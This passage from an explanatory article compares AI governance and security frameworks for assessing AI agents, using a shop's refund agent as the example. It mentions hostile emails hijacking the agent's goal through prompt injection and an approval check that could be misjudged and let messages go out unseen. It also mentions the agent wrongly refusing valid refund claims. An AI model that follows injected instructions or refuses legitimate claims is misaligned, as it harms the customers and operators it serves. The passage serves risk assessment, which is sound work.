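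The Help Net Security article gives practical advice, but much of the useful detail doesn't come from the two frameworks. The article recommends measuring an agent's risk by its autonomy, the breadth of its permissions and the sensitivity of its data. The NIST framework leaves the choice of measures to the organisation, while TrustX ARC has dimensions for all three. The article therefore shows that a company can fit agents into an existing process once it knows what to ask about them, and the agent-specific methods supply those questions.

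Cheng and colleagues accept that the general frameworks set important objectives and controls, but point out that none prescribes how to govern an agent's growing autonomy while it runs. In the framework they propose to fill that gap, the agent begins by assisting people and gains independence in stages as it proves reliable, while software enforces rules about when it must ask for approval.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this extra layer with an email agent for customer service, much like the refund agent. In the agent's log, a person must approve a message "after email is generated", and a language model decides whether that condition has been met. In the example, the condition was met and the system asked for approval. If the model had judged wrongly, the message might have gone out without anyone seeing it. For a condition this simple, a fixed rule of the kind Microsoft recommends would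 be safer. Cheng and colleagues also allow for fixed rules. They present the example as an illustration, not a test, so it can't show that the extra layer works better than an ordinary process with well-chosen limits.

The general frameworks are enough to organise the work, including deciding who owns the shop's refund agent and when to review it, but not to find the risks. An assessor could carefully work through all four NIST functions without checking what a stray token allows. Dhiman, who has no agent method of his own to promote, likewise concludes that the three frameworks he compares address agents only partially. The missing content is fairly small, though. A list of capabilities and credentials, a check for dangerous combinations and a few tests with hostile emails would cover most of what the refund agent needs.

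### Combining them, and what goes wrong

Dhiman describes how an organisation could list its AI systems and record the legal class of each, assemble controls for each class, decide what evidence will show that the controls work, and then keep the record up to date. An agent-specific method fits between recording the classes and assembling the controls, when the organisation has to find out what could go wrong with a particular agent. Security guidance then supplies many of the controls.

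The shop would need only one entry in its risk register for the payment key. The entry would record the possible loss, the more limited key that replaces the old one, the test of the new key's limits, and the employee who can cancel the key. It would also require a new review whenever the refund limit changes. An ISO auditor, a security team and the agent's assessor could all use this entry.

Using one control as evidence for several documents is efficient, but the control is double counted if it lowers the same rating more than once. This happens when an AIVSS assessor enters employee approval of refunds both under autonomy and as a safeguard, even though the employee checks each refund only once.

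The same risk can also enter a combined register several times. A hostile email to the refund agent could appear as prompt injection through data in GovTech ARC, as goal hijack in the OWASP Top 10, as goal manipulation in AIVSS and as a technique in MITRE ATLAS. Four entries would overstate the danger, and someone might assign four owners to it. A single entry that references all four lists and records the loss once is better.

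Other problems may have no owner. When the refund agent refuses a valid claim, the lawyer has already classified the agent as probably not high-risk, and the security team sees no breach. TrustX ARC has no dimension for this error. GovTech ARC includes biased decisions among its hazards, and the NIST framework lists fairness, but somebody at the shop still has to decide to examine refusals. Nobody will see a reason to do so in the accounts, because each wrongful refusal saves the shop up to 200 euros.
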